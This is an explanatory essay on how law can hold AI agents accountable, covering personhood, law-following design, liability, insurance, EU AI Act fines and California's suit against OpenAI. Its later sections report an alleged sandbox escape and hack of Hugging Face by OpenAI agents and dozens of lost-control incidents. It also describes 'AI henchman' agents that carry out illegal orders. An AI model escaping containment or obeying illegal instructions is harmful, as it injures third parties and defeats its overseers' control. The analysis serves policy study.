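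*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties, so that the law could sanction an AI agent without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. The paper's precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship. If the owner is abroad or hides behind other companies, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the people the ship harmed.

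They apply this to an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it caused harm, the victim would have nobody to sue. A court that could treat the agent as a defendant could seize its funds or order someone to stop its software. This would work even if the agent were as indifferent to punishment as a ship, because the seized money would compensate the victim and the agent could no longer pay for its servers.

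Operators could use agents with legal standing to avoid responsibility. A company could register its agent as a separate legal person with 1,000 euros, then tell the victim of a million-euro error to collect from the agent. Legal standing for agents is therefore easiest to defend where no responsible person exists or can be found. In other cases, it should add to the operator's liability rather than replace it.

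### Agents that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or property. Developers would build agents to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, so compliance wouldn't depend on the agent fearing punishment.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law-following AI is needed because human wrongdoers often depend on helpers, who may refuse an illegal order or report it, partly from fear of punishment. An AI agent that obeys its operator in everything and isn't deterred by punishment, which they call an "AI henchman", would remove this check. Suppose a company's director tells an AI agent that handles payments to send money to a supplier that doesn't exist. A human bookkeeper might refuse for fear of prison. A law-following agent would refuse because it is designed to obey the law, and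 the money would still stay in the account.

Liability for the director might come too late, or not at all if nobody found out. Building the agent to refuse could prevent the payment. But the agent would have to recognise that the order was illegal, which is often hard because laws can be vague, conflict between countries or depend on facts that aren't in the agent's records. An agent that refused whenever it was in doubt would be of little use. Refusal is most practical for clear and serious offences such as fraud.

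Developers would also have to make the agent follow the law reliably. The written prohibition in the market experiment shows that instructions alone may not be enough, and training raises all the problems of hidden misconduct. A law-following agent is therefore a useful extra barrier, but someone must still answer for it when it fails.

### Liability and the judgment-proof problem

Today, an agent's operator or developer usually answers for its actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and argues that operators can't excuse themselves by saying that an agent was unpredictable. Negligence law generally requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, but not exactly how it would happen. Given the incidents published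 in recent years, a company can foresee that an agent might exceed its instructions.

Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the operator took too little care, whereas under strict liability the operator pays for the harm however careful it was. With strict liability, the victim does not have to prove what precautions were reasonable for a new technology, and the operator has a reason to consider whether to use an agent at all. Blycha and colleagues regard the use of strict liability for AI agents as an open question. They warn that this liability could discourage companies from using agents unless the companies have practical ways to manage it, including insurance.

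Either rule loses force if the operator can't pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. Suppose a small company has 1 million euros in assets, and its agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing 10 million euros of damage to others. A safeguard that costs 50,000 euros a year would halve that chance. It would prevent expected damage of

0.01 × €10 million = €100,000

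and is therefore worth its price. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so the safeguard saves the company itself only

0.01 × €1 million = €10,000

and it has no financial reason to buy it. Increasing the damages to 20 million euros would change nothing. A larger company could get into the same position deliberately by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

Insurance can restore the incentive to install the safeguard, but only if the insurer can verify that the company has done so. Otherwise the premium is the same either way. If premiums equal the expected damage, full cover costs 200,000 euros a year without the safeguard and 100,000 with it, so the company saves money by installing it. Without insurance, the company's own expected loss is only 20,000 euros, so it won't buy such a policy voluntarily. The law would have to require insurance, as many countries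 do for drivers.

AI agents are hard to insure because serious failures are too rare for insurers to estimate their likelihood well from past records. Copies of one model can also fail together, so an insurer with a thousand customers might face a thousand claims in the same week. Insurers usually respond to such risks by excluding some losses and capping payouts, so insurance would only partly solve the judgment-proof problem, in which those liable can't pay for the harm they cause.

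Victims also have to find out whom to sue. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company and checks the relevant legal rules as the agent acts. This would make agents easier to trace, but only if someone had registered them. To enforce registration through the market, they suggest that companies refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

### Fines and lawsuits

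Authorities can impose fines even when no victim can afford to sue. Articles 99 and 101 of the European Union's AI Act set maximum fines, each as a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover.

| Breach | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
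| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, but only if they acted intentionally or negligently. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could pay up to 600 million. Under Article 99, smaller companies face the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of 10 million euros would pay at most 300,000 for most breaches. The fines for high-risk systems will matter little until the postponed duties begin. The paying agent would probably not count as high-risk, so ordinary liability is likely to be the bigger concern for its operator.

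American authorities have relied on older laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state accuses OpenAI of failing to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified.

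California wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of about 80 alleged incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and asks for injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

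### Do these costs change what agents do?

A fine on a developer affects an agent only if someone responds by adding a gate, retraining the model, narrowing its permissions or keeping it out of use. A company that finds it cheaper to pay the fine will leave the agent as it is. Monitoring that uses a fifth as much computing power as the agents do probably costs OpenAI far more than $400,000, so avoiding a penalty of that size wouldn't justify the expense.

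An injunction can be more effective because it can specify what the company must change. California's complaint alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If the allegation is true, a court could order OpenAI to make training runs stop automatically when it detects an escape. That would limit what the next agent could do, whether or not the agent knew about the order. However, a court needs technical advice to write such an order well, and an order about one failure may not address the next.

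Penalties can also make misconduct harder to discover. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators of more than 80. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). These claims are unproven, but any company that is penalized for each incident it reports has a reason to report fewer, or to monitor less so that it finds fewer.

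If outsiders learned of only a third of incidents, a fine would have to be at least three times what a company gained from poor safeguards to deter it. Regulators can discourage concealment by penalising it separately, as the EU does with misleading information, and by treating companies that report promptly more leniently. Competition law offers a precedent for such leniency. When the EU fined truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros for a cartel in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel, as Idowu and colleagues recount.

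It is too early to tell how much legal pressure has changed developers' behaviour. OpenAI paused training and strengthened its monitoring months before California sued, so the suit itself can't have caused those steps. The company may have feared regulators, worried about its reputation or been alarmed by what its agents had done, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

Liability changes an AI agent's behaviour most when it falls on whoever can add the missing check. If a company whose agent pays its suppliers has to reimburse them for every payment that goes to a fraudster, calling to confirm each change of bank details pays for itself after a few prevented frauds. If the company's contract makes the developer bear the loss instead, the company has less reason to call, and the developer can't call on its behalf.
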